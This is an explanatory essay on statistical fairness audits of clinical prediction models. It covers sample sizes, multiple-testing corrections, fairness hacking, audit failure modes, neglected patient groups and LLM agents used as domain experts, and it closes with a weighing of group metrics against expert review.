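Suspicions like this can come from reading files. *Asthma Exacerbation Prediction and Risk Factor Analysis* describes a patient whom a model had probably missed. The patient had had breathing problems about six months earlier, but the diagnosis codes were all for heart disease and high blood pressure. The researchers thought records of more relevant symptoms were probably missing.

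The nurse's suspicion is too vague to test, so the auditors first have to define a sparse record, for example as one with fewer than three visits in two years. Since the nurse thinks the model misses people, the natural statistic is the false negative rate, and the claim becomes that this rate is higher for patients with sparse records than for other patients. The auditors write down the definition and the claim before they open the held-out data, which neither the nurse nor the model's developers have used.

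They also need enough patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. Suppose the auditors want to tell a false negative rate of 20% from one of 30%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of true cases needed in each group is

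(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The first factor comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% power, the second measures random variation in the two rates, and the divisor is the square of the gap between them. Detecting a gap half as wide therefore takes about four times as many cases.

Only patients who develop diabetes count towards the 290 cases needed in each group. If 10% of patients do, the auditors need 2,900 patients per group. If only 15% of patients have sparse records, a random sample would need more than 19,000 people to include enough of them, so sampling the two groups separately requires fewer patients. If the hospital decides in advance to tolerate a gap of 5 points, showing that a true gap of 10 points exceeds this tolerance would take about 1,160 cases per group.

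Say the held-out data contain 300 true cases in each group, and the model misses 93 (31%) of those with sparse records and 60 (20%) of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 18 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 500. The test supports the nurse's suspicion but doesn't confirm her explanation, because patients with sparse records might be harder to predict for some other reason. The auditors could check by deleting visits from fuller records and seeing whether the model's scores fall.

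Real data contain a similar gap. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) found, in a study of 134,513 Americans, that the share of cases a diabetes model detected was 9.4 percentage points lower among people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Adding self-reported conditions raised the share detected in this group by 11.2 points. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (2023) describes the Florida patients with incomplete records as mostly members of racial and ethnic minorities. A comparison by race might therefore reveal part of the nurse's problem, though not its cause.

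A lack of medical care can also keep the test from detecting the problem. Suppose 400 patients with sparse records have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed only 300 of them. The model misses 60 of the diagnosed patients and 90 of the undiagnosed ones. Its true false negative rate is 150/400, or 38%, but the hospital would calculate 60/300 from the diagnosed patients alone, or 20%, the same as for everyone else. To find the missing cases, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients with sparse records for diabetes.

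### Testing many suspicions

An open-ended search rarely produces just one suspicion. Suppose the auditors test 40 independent subgroups at the 5% level and the model actually treats them all alike. They should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The false alarms can be large. If each of the 40 groups has 50 true cases and an underlying false negative rate of 20%, the worst-looking group will typically have an observed rate of about a third. An experienced clinician could probably think of a reason for the high rate, but in new data that group's rate would usually be close to 20%.

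This is why the search and the test need different data. *SubROC* (2025), a program that searches for groups on which a model performs unusually well or badly, uses one part of the data to find candidates and another to test them. It compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and with the same proportion of cases. Splitting the data also means that auditors who take only three candidates to the held-out data have to correct for three tests there instead of 40.

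The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result must have a p-value of 0.00125 or less to count as significant. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real gap exists. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to at most 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends it only for independent groups, but the 5% limit also holds for overlapping ones. The stricter level requires a larger sample, so telling 20% from 30% takes about 610 true cases per group instead of 290.

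The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit, which is its rank multiplied by 0.05/40. It then flags every result down to the last one that meets its limit. Suppose these are the four smallest p-values and the other 36 are above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
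| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.00375 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.005 | Not flagged | Not flagged |

For independent tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction can keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5% or less. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès proved that, for yes-or-no measures, this guarantee also holds in large samples when groups overlap, as women and young women do. But no correction can make up for inaccurate p-values. In simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), two of the methods compared still raised far too many false alarms after the correction.

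### Fairness hacking

An auditor can also exploit this freedom on purpose, since a critic of the model may want to find a significant gap and its vendor may want to avoid one. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this: adding or removing groups until the result changes, and trying different metrics until one gives the desired answer.

They demonstrated both on an American health survey, using a model that predicts how much care people use. The model appeared biased against white people on 4 of 12 metrics and against black people on the other 8, so a vendor and a critic could each cite a correct figure to support opposing claims.

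The survey also contained 134 yes-or-no attributes. These are the racial gaps in percentage points, with the usual 95% intervals and with intervals corrected for 134 tests:

| Gap between racial groups in | Estimate | Usual interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

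After the correction, the first two intervals include zero, so those gaps are no longer significant. A company could therefore hide a racial gap by testing race alongside 133 unimportant attributes. Auditors can prevent this by listing the groups of obvious concern beforehand and correcting for the exploratory tests separately.

The details of an evaluation give an auditor even more ways to reach different results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance, then evaluated each one in 28 ways. They compared white people with everyone else or all racial groups with one another, kept or dropped certain groups, and used either the full data or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco. Their metric was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 94.5% of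 the models, changing only the evaluation moved this metric by at least 0.9.

Tiny groups probably explain much of this. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and a group with two or three people in the test data can easily have an error rate of 0% or 100%. An auditor could not change a well-measured gap nearly as much. Still, one fairly typical model had a gap of 0.64 in the full evaluation and 0 in another. Simson and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable evaluation and publishing the whole range of results.

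Thresholds are just as easy to adjust. A gap of 6 points fails a limit of 5 and passes a limit of 10, so a limit chosen after seeing the result is of very little use. Expert suspicions can be adjusted in the same way. If the nurse's colleagues define a sparse record as three visits, then five, then ten, they are running three tests and may report only the best result.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering the groups and metrics before the analysis and labelling everything else as exploratory. Clinicians can help choose the metric by saying which mistake does the most harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives two examples. A sepsis alarm should have equal false negative rates across groups, because delayed treatment can kill. Calibration matters more for a score that doctors use when talking to families about a patient's chance of survival, because the doctors rely on the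 number itself.

### When an audit finds no disparity

Roy and colleagues mainly studied how audits fail. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, built an audit procedure called KAISEN, and deliberately broke its assumptions. Because they had created the disparities, they could tell when the audit missed one. The results show how an audit can go wrong, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

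One cause was small groups. KAISEN measured disparities with the same metric that Simson and colleagues used, shown here in percentage points:

| Characteristic | Average gap | Gap it could reliably detect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The audit found no significant gap by age for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the audit could easily have missed even a gap of 20 points. The gap by race was wider than the gap by food security but was significant less often, because the smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease. The detection limits, or the smallest gaps the audit could reliably detect, are rough because they depend only on the smallest group. Roy and colleagues advise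 printing these limits beside every result.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how to calculate this limit. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants, including all four from one group. This would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so even the most extreme result for that group is not significant at the 5% level.

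KAISEN also failed when given the wrong columns. One of its tests checks for features that act as proxies for group membership. It replaces a disadvantaged group's values in the suspected columns with those of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. With the right columns, the audit identified the cause of the disparity, or its absence, in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues also gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model caused a disparity. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to faulty outcome records in the other 12, without any warning that the columns were wrong.

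They conclude that auditors should choose the columns beforehand and justify them with domain knowledge. A nurse who knows that some patients can't afford check-ups could suggest including the number of visits. A statistician could look for columns that correlate with group membership, but would find it harder to tell whether each one reflects illness or access to care.

### Which groups health studies compare

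Researchers seldom look beyond a few standard groups. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024:

| Type of group | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Demographic, such as sex, race or age | 90% |
| Socioeconomic, such as income or insurance | 19% |
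| Clinical, such as another disease | 14% |
| Institutional, such as the make of scanner | 5% |

None of the studies compared patients by disability or by how well they spoke English. The review also cites a breast cancer screening system that performed about equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain kinds of image and tumour.

Mahamadou and colleagues then interviewed 28 clinicians, developers and patients about three tools at Stanford's hospital system, and collected 11 more groups that might be at risk. One tool advises doctors to skip blood tests whose results are likely to be stable. A clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, who need monitoring even if their recent results look steady. Another tool screens electrical recordings of the heart for a rare heart disease. One of its developers pointed out that a pattern suggesting disease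 in some patients can be normal in a young black athlete.

This is good evidence that people who know the setting can name groups that standard audits leave out, though the experts did not name all of them. A clinician and patients both raised the problem of limited English, and a patient suggested that one tool might work less well for people from outside Stanford. One clinician could not think of any way the blood test tool might be unfair to racial minorities, but that doesn't show that it was fair to them.

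The researchers did not test whether the tools served the 11 groups worse. Testing all 11 at the 5% level would give a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent and no group was at a disadvantage. Some tests would be impossible at first because hospitals do not reliably record whether patients have limited English or unstable housing. In those cases, the most useful result of the interviews might be that hospitals add a field for this information to the patient record.

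### A language model in the expert's role

Interviewing people about every model takes time that hospitals may not have. In *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) describe an "expertise bottleneck" in which about 70% of American hospitals use predictive models in their patient records, but a review by specialists can take months. They tested whether a language model could do part of the review.

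Their system had two agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task. The Domain Expert Agent searched 39 articles on colorectal cancer in people under 50 and summarised the known disparities between groups. The Fairness Consultant Agent used that summary to recommend metrics and groups to compare. The researchers ran each setup 100 times with three language models.

Each answer's score was a numerical measure of how close its meaning was to that of a single reference statement. A researcher and then a clinician revised the statement for the first agent, and a fairness researcher reviewed the one for the second. Searching the articles raised the first agent's average score from 0.79 to 0.83 with the largest language model. For the second agent, the benefit was clear with the smallest model but not with the mid-sized one.

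Neither agent examined a predictive model or found any unfairness in one. A high score means that an answer resembled what the specialists had written, but Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer could still get an important fact wrong. An agent could also raise its score by repeating disparities that researchers had already published, whereas an exploratory audit is supposed to find new ones. The language models were small and freely available, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

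Other systems can test the possible problems they find. *EvalRx* (2026) uses agents to look for patterns in a model's failures, turns each suspected pattern into a test that a computer can run, and corrects for the number of tests. It can also report that a result is inconclusive. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* describes software that queries a model to find the kinds of cases in which the model treats groups most differently, though someone has to specify the groups first.

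A held-out test works equally well whether a suspicion came from a nurse or a language model. A hospital could therefore collect suspicions from both and compare how many from each pass the test. This would measure the value of an agent or an expert much better than scoring how closely their suspicions match a reference statement.

### The argument over replacing the metrics

The best reason to replace metrics with experts is that experts can spot some faults from a single case. If a tool recommends skipping a blood test for a patient who has just restarted blood thinners after a bleed, a doctor can object immediately. It would be absurd to wait for 290 such patients to be harmed, and a hospital might never see that many patients with a rare condition. Metrics can also do harm if managers treat "no significant gap" as proof of fairness and stop looking for problems.

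The best reason to keep the metrics is that they can reveal other faults that are invisible in any single case. If a model misses 30% of cases in one group and 20% in another, each missed patient may look like an ordinary mistake. For example, Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in black patients as in white patients. A nurse would see only a normal reading, but the study's researchers found the pattern by comparing readings with blood samples from many patients.

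Metrics are also easier to repeat. The students and physicians in the earlier studies often disagreed among themselves, but two analysts with the same data and formula should get the same or nearly the same number. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that changing the numerical settings a computer uses to run a model reversed some verdicts on whether a gap was below 5 points. It reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained that limit and none of the other 43. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but it suggests that the unstable verdicts were mostly ones an auditor should have called inconclusive.

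Hospitals can also use a repeatable number to compare this year's model with last year's, which is hard to do with two experts' impressions. But continuous monitoring can miss deteriorations and raise false alarms. At its middle setting, KAISEN's monitor detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three sets of simulated patients.

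Metrics also usually take less time than expert review. At ten minutes a file, an expert would need almost 100 hours to read 290 cases from each of two groups, and would have to read another 290 for a third. A computer can compare the groups in seconds if the hospital already records the outcome and each patient's group. If either is missing, as with limited English, someone first has to collect it, and a few hours with an experienced nurse may be a quicker way to start.

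The case for replacing group fairness metrics with expert audits is therefore strong only for faults that an expert can establish from one decision or from the model's reasoning. To show that a model misses a larger share of true cases in one group than in another, the expert has to compare the groups' false negative rates (missed cases divided by true cases), and that comparison is itself a group fairness metric.
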